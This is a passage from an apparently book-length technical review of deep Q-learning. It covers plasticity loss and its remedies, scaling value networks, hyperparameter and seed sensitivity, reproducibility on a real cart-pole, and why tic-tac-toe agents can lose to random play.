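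In *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether DQN's network loses plasticity, the ability to learn, during training. Every 5,000 steps, they copied the network's weights and trained the copy for 2,000 steps on random targets. Larger final errors in later copies than in early ones would mean the network had lost plasticity. Later copies took longer to reduce their error but did not get stuck at a higher error.

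### Overfitting to early data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training too heavily on early data can impair later learning. They had a SAC agent collect 100 transitions with a simulated four-legged robot, updated it 100,000 times on those transitions, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions. They call this tendency to overfit early experience "primacy bias".

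Nobody trains an agent that way, but SAC also performed poorly with nine updates per step. Nikishin and colleagues gave the replay memory of this failing agent to a new agent with random weights, which quickly approached the best possible performance. The data were therefore good enough, and the fault lay in the old agent's networks. (Unlike the passive networks in the earlier experiments, the new agent could also act and correct its own errors.)

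Replay strengthens the bias because old transitions have had more chances to be sampled. If the agent keeps every transition and samples uniformly, then by step one million it has drawn a transition from step 1,000 about ten times as often as one from step 500,000.

*Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, 2024) partly disputes the overfitting explanation. When agents trained with many updates per step, their Q-values were far too high early on, even for states and actions in the data. The paper links this to overestimated values for unseen actions, which the optimiser's momentum pushed higher still. Scaling the features to unit length let these agents learn without resets. Some of what looks like primacy bias may therefore be the familiar problem of diverging values.

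### Features that collapse onto a few dimensions

The last hidden layer of a network describes each state with a list of features, from which the output layer computes the values. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many independent directions these features use. They put the features of many states in a matrix and computed its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, which give the strength of each direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that account for 99% of the total:

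effective rank = min { k : (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99 }

When the effective rank is low, the output layer can't easily change the value of one state without changing many others. In DQN agents trained on recorded Atari data, the effective rank often fell to between 20 and 100, although the output layer received 512 features.

To find the cause, Kumar and colleagues trained networks to predict the values of a fixed policy. The effective rank collapsed when the targets were bootstrapped, but not when they were the returns the policy had collected. In a small grid world, the rank collapsed even when they reinitialized the network with random weights before each round of fitting, so accumulated damage to the weights could not be the whole cause.

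Their theory attributes the collapse to repeated fitting, which compounds small losses. Suppose every state leads back to itself, γ is 0.99, and the rewards contain a broad pattern and a fine one, each of size 1. Each pattern then has size 100 in the true values. Suppose also that each fit reproduces 99% of the broad pattern but only 50% of the fine one, because gradient descent learns broad patterns first.

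| Targets | Broad pattern | Fine pattern |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 100 | 100 |
| One fit to observed returns | 99 | 50 |
| Repeated fits to bootstrapped targets | 49.7 | 0.99 |

Ordinary regression loses half of the fine pattern, while bootstrapping loses almost all of it, because each new target is computed from the previous fit, which has already lost some of the pattern.

Kumar and colleagues then added a penalty, σ₁² − σ_d², that keeps the singular values closer together. In a test with little recorded data, it improved DQN on all 16 Atari games, by a median of 74.5%. When the agents collected their own data, it improved Rainbow by 20.6% but made DQN 11.5% worse. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the penalty treats a symptom rather than the underlying cause.

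Later work weakened the case that low rank causes poor performance. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) found a link between the two when varying only a few settings of one algorithm. In a much broader search, the link disappeared, and on Atari it almost reversed. Some changes, such as a different activation function or an extra loss, raised the rank without improving the scores. The study also found that bootstrapping alone could not explain the collapse in rank.

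### Units that stop responding

A ReLU unit passes back no gradient while its output is zero. If its input is negative for every state, its incoming weights therefore stop changing. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each unit by its average activation relative to the rest of its layer:

s_i = average |h_i| / mean of these averages over the layer

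Here h_i is the unit's output. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ, so with τ = 0.1 a dormant unit has at most a tenth of the layer's average activation.

The share of dormant units in DQN rose steadily during training. To test whether moving targets were responsible, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier with either fixed or periodically reshuffled labels. The number of dormant units fell with fixed labels but rose with reshuffled ones, jumping at each shuffle. When they trained DQN on a fixed dataset, dormant units still accumulated with the usual bootstrapped targets but became fewer with fixed random targets. Changing targets therefore seem to contribute more to dormancy than changing data.

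Removing the dormant units during training did not lower DQN's scores, so they no longer contributed anything. But they may limit what the network can learn later. Sokar and colleagues took a DQN network with many dormant units and trained it to imitate a better agent. The network's performance got worse as training went on, while a new network kept improving on the same task. This doesn't prove that dormancy was the cause, since the old network's other weights had changed too.

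### Growing weights and a harder loss surface

Growing weights slow learning in a normalised network. *SingularClip* (2026) expresses this slowdown as a falling effective learning rate, α/‖θ‖, where α is the nominal learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. This formula suits optimisers such as Adam, whose steps depend little on the size of the gradient.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, trained several types of network on images for 15 million updates, repeatedly giving the images new random labels. In every type, the weights grew as the networks lost plasticity. Networks with normalisation learned each new set of labels less well as their weights grew. In networks without normalisation, the weights grew early and then levelled off as units saturated, meaning their outputs hardly responded to their inputs.

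Training also changes the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves steeply in one direction, the learning rate must be small enough not to overshoot there, which slows progress in every flatter direction. In the 2023 paper, Lyle and colleagues compared gradient descent with random steps of the same size from the same starting weights. The steepest curvature grew much faster under gradient descent, and the gradients for different inputs began to conflict. Moving the weights randomly did much less damage.

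*Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023) attributes the problem to a drop in the number of directions in which the loss surface curves. The two explanations are compatible, since the surface can be steep in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest.

### Causes and symptoms

To test the proposed causes, Lyle's group trained 128 DQN agents on simple image-classification tasks. They compared plasticity with weight size, feature rank, weight rank and the number of inactive units. Each measure correlated positively with plasticity in some tasks and negatively in others, so none can explain plasticity loss on its own.

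That result doesn't rule out weight growth as one cause among several. According to the 2024 paper, when all of a network's units saturate, its weights stop growing because no gradient reaches them. A badly damaged network can therefore have smaller weights than a healthier one, even if large weights impair learning.

Lyle and colleagues also found two reasons why Q-learning damages a network's ability to learn more than ordinary supervised learning does. One is that its targets can change abruptly. When they replaced only 1% of the image labels at a time, the network lost little plasticity. Replacing more at once did more damage, even when the total number of replacements was the same.

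Adam can make an abrupt change worse. It divides an average of recent gradients by an estimate of their size, and with common settings the estimate adapts much more slowly than the average. As with RMSProp, large gradients after a run of tiny ones can then cause an oversized step, which for Adam with these settings can be up to 6.6 times the learning rate. In the 2023 experiments, such steps could saturate most of a network's ReLU units. DQN's usual optimiser settings reduce the risk by adding a larger constant to the divisor.

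The other reason is that Q-values often start near zero and grow during training. In the image task, a good agent receives a reward of 1 at almost every step, so its values approach 100 at γ = 0.99. To isolate this effect, Lyle and colleagues trained networks on fixed random targets with a constant added, then gave them new targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks fitted the new targets, even though the first targets had never changed. The features had come to represent mostly the constant, which can also cause low effective rank, even without bootstrapping. Learning values by classification with two-hot targets removed the problem at γ = 0.99, which may explain part of why classification losses help.

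Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss. The 2024 paper describes shifts in the inputs to individual units as a common mechanism, but *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (2025) presents a method that preserves plasticity despite a large initial shift. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, write that many measures correlate with plasticity loss but that its causal mechanisms remain unclear.

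### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies replace some of the weights or stop them from reaching a bad state.

| Remedy | How it works | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic resets | Give some or all layers new random weights but keep the replay memory | Temporary drops in performance; a large memory |
| ReDo | Give dormant units new incoming weights and set their outgoing weights to 0 | A threshold to tune; can miss units that no longer learn |
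| Continual backpropagation | Keep replacing a few of the least useful units during training | A measure of usefulness and a replacement rate to choose |
| Pull towards initial weights | Add λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where θ₀ holds the initial weights | A stored copy of the weights; may block good solutions far from the start |
| LayerNorm and weight decay | Keep activations and weights in a moderate range | Weight decay can interfere with learning the values |

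Nikishin and colleagues tested resets on three agents, SPR, SAC and DrQ. SPR is related to Rainbow but also learns to predict its own future features. Resetting its last layer every 20,000 steps raised its typical score on 26 Atari games from 0.380 to 0.478 of human level. On simulated control tasks, resets raised SAC's typical score from 501 to 656, and that of DrQ, which learns from images, from 569 to 762. The agents usually recovered within a few thousand steps of a reset because they kept their stored experience. Erasing that experience as well seriously hurt performance, so resets suit agents that can store most of it.

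Even a brief drop in performance can be unacceptable outside a simulator. *AltNet* (2025) describes a way to reduce the drop by keeping several networks and resetting only one at a time, though this multiplies the computation.

ReDo, a method from Sokar and colleagues, replaces only dormant units, so it changes far less of the network than resets do. It barely affects the network's output, since dormant units contribute little and their replacements start with outgoing weights of 0. On 17 Atari games with one update per step, ReDo outperformed both resets and weight decay. Resetting random or highly active units instead made performance collapse.

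But ReDo works less well in some newer designs. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that ReDo failed to identify the units that had stopped learning in BRO's network. That network has LayerNorm and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer. The paper recommends measuring each unit's gradient instead, because an active unit may be learning nothing.

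Continual backpropagation can act on units before they become dormant. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an early version of a paper that Dohare and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, tested it on a sequence of thousands of image-classification tasks. Networks lost plasticity severely under ordinary training but kept it under continual backpropagation. The paper's reinforcement learning experiment was only preliminary, so the main evidence comes from supervised learning.

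Combining LayerNorm with weight decay worked best in the supervised tests that Lyle and colleagues ran in 2024. On Atari, LayerNorm brought modest gains to C51 and Rainbow, but penalising large weights interfered with learning. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) found that standard ways of regularising networks outperformed most techniques designed for reinforcement learning, and that LayerNorm reduced overestimation more than methods made for that purpose.

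*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of about fifty methods, recommends starting with LayerNorm or with spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can amplify its input. It also warns that results are hard to compare because the field has no standard tests.

*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a more recent comparison, added resets, LayerNorm or both to SAC on simulated control tasks at three levels of observation noise. Resets alone did best at every level, ahead of the combination, and their advantage grew with the noise. LayerNorm is still the easier first choice, but adding it to an agent that already uses resets may not help.

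### How BBF made data reuse and a larger network pay

Making more updates per step lets an agent learn more from the same data, but it also worsens primacy bias and dormancy. Regular resets eased this trade-off in SR-SPR, a version of SPR that could make up to 16 updates per step without losing performance. But its scores collapsed when its network became much larger.

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) overcame this in *Bigger, Better, Faster* with an agent called BBF. They trained it on 26 Atari games for 100,000 steps each, or about two hours of play. BBF uses a 15-layer residual network with layers four times the usual width, and makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many as DQN.

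BBF resets its network every 40,000 updates, which at this rate is about every five and a half minutes of play. It gives the final layers new random weights and moves the weights of the earlier layers halfway towards random values, compared with 20% of the way in SR-SPR. Over the next 10,000 updates, the number of rewards in each target falls from 10 to 3 and γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997. This schedule helps the network learn quickly after a reset and then estimate long-term values more accurately.

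BBF's typical score was above human level, and it beat SR-SPR by about 45% of human level at every number of updates per step tested. On a wider set of 55 games, BBF played for two hours and scored roughly as well as DQN does after 256 hours. It still fell short of human level on some games. A run took ten hours on half of a high-end graphics processor.

Resets were essential to BBF but not sufficient, since SR-SPR used them too. BBF also did worse without weight decay, without the loss for predicting future features, or without the target network. The target network had seemed optional in earlier agents of this kind but became critical in the larger network.

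### Making value networks larger

Several studies from 2025 looked for ways to enlarge value networks without resets. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) first added layers to PQN. Its scores, gradients and effective rank collapsed, and more of its units became dormant. PQN already has LayerNorm, so normalisation alone did not prevent these problems.

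The gradient for an early layer is a product of one factor for each later layer. If each factor shrinks the gradient by a fifth, about 11% of it is left after ten layers. Creus Castanyer and colleagues countered this shrinkage by feeding the image features directly into every later layer, which gives gradients a shorter path back. They also replaced the usual optimiser with Kron, which adjusts its steps using an estimate of the curvature.

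With both changes, PQN improved on 90% of 57 Atari games, by a median of 83%. Kron also helped SimBa, a network designed for scaling that already has LayerNorm and residual connections. As SimBa grew, its performance collapsed with its default optimiser but improved with Kron. However, Kron needs more computation per update.

The same changes helped on the long-horizon robot tasks from Park's study. In the giant maze, several methods that had largely failed performed nearly optimally. Park and colleagues had found that enlarging the network helped much less than shortening the horizon, but this result suggests that poor gradient flow was part of the problem.

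Making a network sparse, by leaving out some of its connections, can also help it keep learning. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that large SimBa networks with all their connections developed more dormant units and lost their gradients late in training, while sparse networks kept their plasticity without resets.

*Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) enlarged value networks from 3 million weights to 33 million and 139 million on two difficult control tasks. Fully connected networks without residual connections performed much worse when enlarged. Changing which connections the network used during training gave the best results, but neither this nor a better architecture was enough on its own.

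Larger networks also need different training settings. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) found that larger batches quickly made the Q-values of small networks less accurate but did not harm those of large ones. A batch size chosen for a small network may therefore be too small for a larger one. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) showed that results from small runs can be used to predict how much data and computation larger runs will need, although the networks it studied were relatively small.

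## Sensitivity to hyperparameters and random seeds

Most remedies for an unstable network add hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the interval between resets or the strength of a penalty. In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) counted 3 hyperparameters for tabular Q-learning, 16 for the DQN of 2013 and 25 for Rainbow, excluding those that describe the network itself.

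Tabular Q-learning has three hyperparameters, which are the learning rate, the exploration rate ε and the discount factor. The discount factor is part of the problem definition, since changing it changes Q∗. The other two mainly affect speed, as long as they meet the conditions for convergence. DQN adds more, including the batch size, the replay capacity, the target update period and several optimiser constants. With a network, a poor choice can change the result as well as the training time.

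### Why settings cannot be tuned one at a time

Suppose an action's value is given by a single weight that starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.001, Adam moves the weight by about 0.001 per update while the error keeps its sign, so the weight reaches a target of 1 in about 1,000 updates. If all rewards are 100 times larger, the target is 100 and reaching it takes about 100,000 updates. An agent that copies its target network every 10,000 updates would easily reach the target between copies in the first case, but would get only a tenth of the way there in the second. The best interval between copies therefore depends on both the reward scale and the learning rate.

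Raising the learning rate to 0.1 restores the speed, but it also makes every weight in the hidden layers move 100 times as far per update, even though those weights don't have to grow with the rewards. Changing γ from 0.99 to 0.999 causes similar trouble because it can make the values ten times larger.

Learning rate and replay buffer size can interact too. *OSCToM* (2026) describes an automatic search over 11 hyperparameters of a DQN that helps generate adversarial examples. Nine of the 25 trials diverged, and all nine combined a high learning rate with a replay buffer of at most 10,000 transitions. A search that varied only the learning rate, with a large buffer, could have missed this interaction.

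A grid search tries every combination of settings, so the number of runs grows quickly. Five settings with four values each make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and running each with five seeds takes 5,120 runs. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) reports that one Atari run of 40 million frames took one to two days on a graphics processor. At that rate, the grid would take one processor 14 to 28 years for a single game. A sixth setting with four values would quadruple the time. Varying one setting at a time from a starting point needs only 16 combinations and 80 runs, but it can miss the best combination when settings interact.

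### Which settings carry over

To save computation, researchers usually reuse settings from earlier work or tune on a few games. This can make a method look worse than it is. On Atari games, SimPLe beat Rainbow when both had only 100,000 steps of play, but other researchers then beat SimPLe by changing Rainbow's settings. They called the retuned agent Data-Efficient Rainbow (DER).

Obando-Ceron's group tested how well hyperparameter settings carry over between agents, games and training lengths. They trained DER and DrQ(ε), two DQN variants designed for short training, on 26 Atari games with five seeds. Training lasted either 100,000 steps (400,000 frames) or 100 times as long (40 million frames). The study included about 108,000 training runs.

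Good settings for one agent were often good for the other, though less so for the batch size and the number of rewards in each return. Most did not carry over from short to long training:

| Setting | 100,000 steps | 40 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in each return | about 10 is best | fewer are better, and 1 is best for DER |
| Steps between updates | 1 is best, 6 is poor | 6 is much better than 1 |
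| Width of the convolutional layers | a quarter of the usual width is worst | a quarter of the usual width is best |
| LayerNorm in the fully connected layers | worse than no normalisation | better than the alternatives |
| Constant in Adam's divisor | below 0.00015 | 0.015 |

The last row surprised Obando-Ceron and colleagues, since this constant usually only prevents division by very small numbers. A larger constant also limits Adam's oversized steps, which may matter more in long training.

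Hyperparameter settings carried over least well from one game to another. For DrQ(ε) with 40 million frames, a batch size of 4 was best on Asterix, Breakout, Gopher and Seaquest but worst on nearly all the other games. For DER on Gopher, using one-step returns instead of the standard 10-step returns raised the score about 28-fold. Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raised it 4.5-fold, but 0.99 was best on 12 other games.

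To summarise the results, Obando-Ceron and colleagues ranked each hyperparameter's values in every situation, treating values with overlapping results as ties. They then scored each hyperparameter by taking the gap between each value's best and worst rank, averaging these gaps, and scaling the result to run from 0 to 1. A high score means that the hyperparameter probably needs retuning.

The score makes settings look harder to transfer between games than between agents, because the gap covers 26 games but only two agents. If the five values were ranked at random, the score would average 0.4 across two agents and almost 1 across 26 games. The scores between agents were all below 0.5, which is therefore only weak evidence that settings transfer between agents. The reversals on individual games are more convincing.

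### Measuring sensitivity

Adkins and colleagues measured how much a method gains from tuning for each task separately. If S(h, e) is the score of settings h on task e, then

sensitivity = mean_e [ max_h S(h, e) ] − max_h [ mean_e S(h, e) ]

Adkins and colleagues measure sensitivity as the average score with hyperparameters tuned for each task, minus the average score with the best single setting for all tasks. Suppose one setting scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.85, while the better single setting gives 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20. To make tasks comparable, they scale the scores so that the 5th percentile of all results on a task is 0 and the 95th is 1.

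Another measure is the number of hyperparameters someone must tune for each task to reach 95% of the fully tuned score. It distinguishes a method with one hyperparameter that needs careful tuning from an equally sensitive method with many.

They used both measures to test whether normalisation makes PPO easier to tune, as its supporters often claim. They tried 625 combinations of four settings on five simulated robots, with 200 runs each, for standard PPO and several normalised versions. No version both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. Normalising the advantages, which estimate how much better an action is than the policy's average, raised both. For two of the three ways of normalising them, sensitivity rose more than the score. Normalising the observations may have lowered sensitivity slightly, but the uncertainty was too large to tell.

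Some of the gains from normalisation therefore depend on more tuning, at least in PPO. The experiment normalised the data rather than the network's layers, so it does not show that LayerNorm makes DQN harder to tune. The sensitivity measure is also based only on the best settings, so it does not show how badly a careless choice would perform.

A sensitivity curve plots the score against one hyperparameter, which shows how hard it is to choose a good value. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how to read one. Choosing a value is easy if the curve is nearly flat over a wide range, and difficult if the score changes a lot within a narrow range. A peak at the edge of the tested range suggests that the search may have missed the best value.

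### Why identical settings give different results

A seed fixes the initial weights, the random moves and the batches that the agent draws from memory. In ordinary supervised learning, runs with different seeds still train on the same examples. In Q-learning, a small early difference between runs can change which action has the highest estimated value. The agent then collects different data, which can make the difference grow. A single DQN update can change the preferred action in many states, so this can happen at many points in training.

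Alex Irpan's 2018 essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* describes ten runs on a simple pendulum task that differed only in their random seeds. Three failed, and Irpan remarked that this counted as working. Henderson and colleagues published a study of policy-gradient methods such as PPO the same year and, according to Rawat, found that changing only the seed gave learning curves that did not overlap.

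The problem persists. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games. The table shows scores averaged over all of training, as percentages of each game's range of scores.

| Agent | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Gap between 5th and 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 11.1 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 17.4 |
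| Rainbow | 48.8 | 56.7 | 63.2 | 14.3 |

Rainbow scores much higher than DQN but is only slightly more consistent. In the supervised tasks that Tanaka and Mahmood tested, the gap was at most 5. In their tests of other agents, normalised layers reduced the variation in PPO but generally not in SAC.

Fixing the seed does not always make a run repeatable. *Beyond Model Capacity* (2026) trained PPO to choose investments and repeated one seed several times on the same device. The results spanned about 70% of the range found across 100 different seeds. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, which causes tiny rounding differences that could grow over the 1,200 episodes. Forcing a fixed order makes runs repeatable but slower, and it does not reduce the differences between seeds.

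### Comparing methods with a few runs

Suppose method A averages 100 over many seeds and method B averages 110, with a standard deviation of 20 for each. Three runs of A might score 92, 104 and 125, for an average of 107, while three runs of B score 83, 106 and 120, for an average of 103. None of these scores is unusual, yet the worse method appears to win. If scores follow a normal distribution, this happens quite often:

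| Seeds per method | Chance that A appears better |
|---|---|
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 30 | 3% |

Occasional failures make small samples of seeds even less reliable. Suppose a method scores 100 in 80% of its runs and 0 in the rest, while its rival always scores 70. The first method averages 80 over many runs, but with three seeds a single failure lowers its average to 67. At least one of the three runs fails 49% of the time, so the better method appears worse in about half of such comparisons.

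In 2021 Agarwal and colleagues proposed reporting the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so that one exceptional run has less influence. They combined it with bootstrap confidence intervals, which measure how much the result varies when the runs are redrawn at random many times, with repeats allowed. According to Rawat, several widely cited improvements on Atari with 100,000 steps vanished or reversed when Agarwal and colleagues took this uncertainty into account.

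These statistics help compare methods but do not show how reliable each one is. If 5 of 20 runs score 0 and the other 15 score 100, the interquartile mean is 100, the same as if no run had failed. Tanaka and Mahmood also note that a confidence interval shrinks as researchers add runs, while the spread of the runs stays the same. Even the standard deviation can mislead. On one pendulum task, about 30% of PPO runs failed, but their scores fell outside a band of one standard deviation around the average. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend reporting the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles, along with a plot of every run. But with only five runs, these percentiles depend almost entirely on the best and worst runs.

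### Repeatable learning on a real cart-pole

In *NFQ2.0*, Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025) studied which choices make learning repeatable on real equipment. They revisited neural fitted Q-iteration (NFQ), a 2005 predecessor of DQN. NFQ originally needed extensive tuning, and others could not easily reproduce its results.

Lange and colleagues tested NFQ2.0, an updated version of NFQ, on a cart and track built from standard industrial parts. The cart had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it. NFQ2.0 learned to do this in all five runs within 120 episodes, or about 40 minutes of movement. The researchers then changed one choice at a time.

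| Change | Runs | Episodes before the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 74 to 108 |
| No gradual reduction in cost as the pole rises | 5 | 76 to 234 in four runs; one run failed |
| The same, with one recorded success in the data | 2 | 72 and 107 |
| Two layers of 20 units instead of layers of 256, 256 and 100 | 2 | 424 and 472 |
| A new network after each episode | 1 | 413 |
| A separate output for each action, as in DQN | 3 | 107 to 125 |

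The small network's results are far outside the usual range, so two runs are fairly convincing evidence. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison for separate outputs is inconclusive. The run with new networks also computed targets once per episode instead of four times, which may explain part of its delay.

The task setup mattered as much as the algorithm. Without the gradual reduction in cost, the agent had to reach the goal by luck before it could learn anything useful, which is why one recorded success helped so much. The agent also needed a memory of recent events, because commands took about two control steps to have an effect. The standard setup gave the network the last six states and actions. With only the current ones, the agent never balanced the pole, but two were enough and 12 did no harm. In contrast, keeping ε fixed at 0 or 0.1 made no clear difference to the speed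 of learning.

Even the repeatable version got noticeably worse after about 200 episodes in all five runs, so when to stop training is another hyperparameter to choose.

### Automated tuning

Choosing the best of many noisy results tends to overestimate how good it is, as the maximum in Q-learning's target does. If all 1,024 combinations in the grid were equally good, the best average over five seeds would still be about 1.45 standard deviations too high. Lange's group saw a similar effect when choosing policies. The policy that looked best in one run took 59 steps to stabilise the pole in its first test, but averaged 76 in five more.

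Che, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL*, address this with a search that also penalises variation between runs:

objective = average score − α × variance of the scores

Here α sets how much the user dislikes risk. With α = 1, settings with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.1 score 0.74, which is higher than the 0.71 for settings with a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.3.

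The search builds a statistical model of the average and variance of results from the settings tried so far, and uses it to pick the next ones. It runs each choice of settings twice to start, and up to 20 times in total. To save runs on clearly poor settings, it stops early if even an optimistic estimate for the current settings is no better than a cautious estimate for the best alternative.

Che and colleagues tested the method on DQN, PPO and SAC, using recorded results for 512 combinations of settings with 50 seeds each. The method ranked best overall and found reliable settings more efficiently than a standard search that considers only the average. It did less well on a group of grid-world tasks where few settings worked at all.

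The search has its own settings, and one of them, α, is hard to choose because the variance grows with the square of the score's scale. If the scores in the example ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, both choices would have a negative objective, and an agent that always scored 0 would rank above them.

### Predicting settings from small runs

Another way to save computation is to find a rule that predicts good settings. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* did this for the batch size B and the learning rate η as the number of updates per step, u, increases:

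B ≈ (b/u)^p and η ≈ (c/u)^q

The constants b, c, p and q come from small runs. If p were 0.5, for example, four times as many updates would require halving the batch size. A smaller batch offsets the overfitting that more updates tend to cause, and a lower learning rate counteracts weight growth and loss of plasticity.

The best batch size and the best learning rate were almost uncorrelated, though both depended on the number of updates per step. Researchers can therefore tune them separately. With five batch sizes, five learning rates and four update frequencies, that takes 40 combinations instead of 100. On one group of tasks, settings predicted by the rule worked better than reusing the settings tuned for two updates per step, especially when the agent made many updates per step.

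The study tested SAC, BRO and PQL (a method designed for large parallel simulations) on 12 control tasks, so the rule still needs testing on DQN. The exponents p and q were the same for all tasks in a group, but b and c differed, so a new task needs some runs of its own. The rule doesn't cover other settings, such as weight decay or the interval between resets.

Network size matters too, because small networks train poorly with large batches. To find out why, *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* trained a second network to fit the main network's targets without influencing them. When the main network was small, the second network had larger errors on new transitions, even if the second network was large. The small network's poor targets were therefore a major cause of the problem, and training with large batches made it worse by fitting those targets more closely.

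## Why a trained agent can lose to a random opponent

A common first test for a game-playing agent is a match against an opponent that picks its moves at random. Agents trained by Q-learning sometimes lose this match, and several well-known Atari agents have scored below random play. Such failures can come from the instabilities described so far, from simple mistakes in how a program handles two players, or from positions that never came up in training.

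### What random play scores

In tic-tac-toe, moving first is a large advantage even when both players move at random. The program *TICTACTOEPROBLEM* goes through all 362,880 orders in which two players can fill the board. The first player wins 58.5% of these games, the second wins 28.8%, and 12.7% are draws. The *May 2018 Puzzle Periodical* (2018), a puzzle column from the US National Security Agency, confirms the share of draws by hand. Sixteen full boards have no three in a row, and each can arise in 5! × 4! orders, so the share is 16 × 120 × 24 / 362,880 = 8/63.

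An agent that wins 45% of its games has done well if it moved second and badly if it moved first, so results mean little unless they are separated by who moved first. A random player that moves first half the time wins 43.7% of its games and loses 43.7%.

An agent can beat these figures even if it ignores its opponent and always takes the first free square, reading from the top left. When it moves first, it completes the top row on its third move unless the opponent has already taken a square in that row, so it wins at least 6/8 × 5/6 = 62.5% of its games. When it moves second, it wins at least 34%.

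The forum post *My DQN doesn't coverge* appears to describe a real example. The poster trained a network on tic-tac-toe, with the starting player chosen at random, and could not get the random opponent's share of wins below about 30%. Changing the layer sizes moved it between 25% and 38%. The poster then found that the results were identical at every learning rate, which meant the network was not learning at all. This is only an anecdote, but it fits the calculation that an untrained network with fixed preferences can do better than random play.

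High scores against a random player can also be misleading. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) tested one network for Connect Four and one for Othello. Against random play, the Connect Four network won over 99% of its games whether it moved first or second, and the Othello network won about 87%. Against a program that searches a few moves ahead, the two networks lost all 1,600 of their games.

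### The same mistake in every game

A random player makes many mistakes, but they vary from game to game. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value makes the same choice every time it sees the same board, so ranking a bad move highest affects every game that reaches that board. An agent that moves second makes its first decision on one of nine boards. If it picks a losing reply on one of them, it will repeat that mistake in one game out of nine, on average, against a random opponent. A bad opening move affects every game the agent starts.

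Small error rates also add up over a game. If the agent chooses wrongly on 10% of boards and the errors are unrelated, the probability of at least one error in a game with four decisions is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A random opponent will miss many chances to exploit these errors, but it usually gets more than one chance.

### Errors in the target

Some agents lose because the program computes the wrong target. In the position below, the agent plays O and moves next. The squares are numbered 1 to 9 from the top left.

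```
X X .
. O .
. . .
```

O has to take square 3 to block X, and perfect play from there leads to a draw. After any other move, X can win immediately. A random player picks square 3 one time in six.

Suppose one network supplies the values for whichever player is to move. After O's move it is X's turn, and a board that is good for X is bad for O. The correct target therefore subtracts the opponent's best value:

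y = r − γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

The usual single-agent formula has a plus sign there. The table shows how O's choice changes if the program uses that formula or makes one of two other mistakes, with γ = 0.9.

| Target | Block at square 3 | Any other move |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | −0.9 |
| Plus sign instead of minus | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Value of 0.8 for the finished board included | 0 | −0.25 |
| Value of 4 for an occupied square included | −3.6 | −3.6 |

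With the plus sign, the agent learns to bring about a quick win for either side. Every move that lets X win next turn is worth 0.9. Blocking is worth less because the earliest win after it, by O, comes one move later. The agent therefore never blocks here and does worse than a random player. But it still values its own immediate wins at 1 and takes them, so it may win enough games for the error to go unnoticed.

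The plus sign is correct if the program treats the opponent as part of the environment. The next state is then the board after the opponent's reply, when it is the agent's turn again, and the agent receives −1 if that reply ends the game. Errors arise when a program mixes the two schemes, as the code in the forum post did by recording both players' moves and using the plus sign for all of them. Another anecdote, *tic tac toe learning*, describes a failure to work out how to define Q-values for two players. An opponent that played randomly except to take obvious wins and block obvious threats beat the resulting agent comprehensively.

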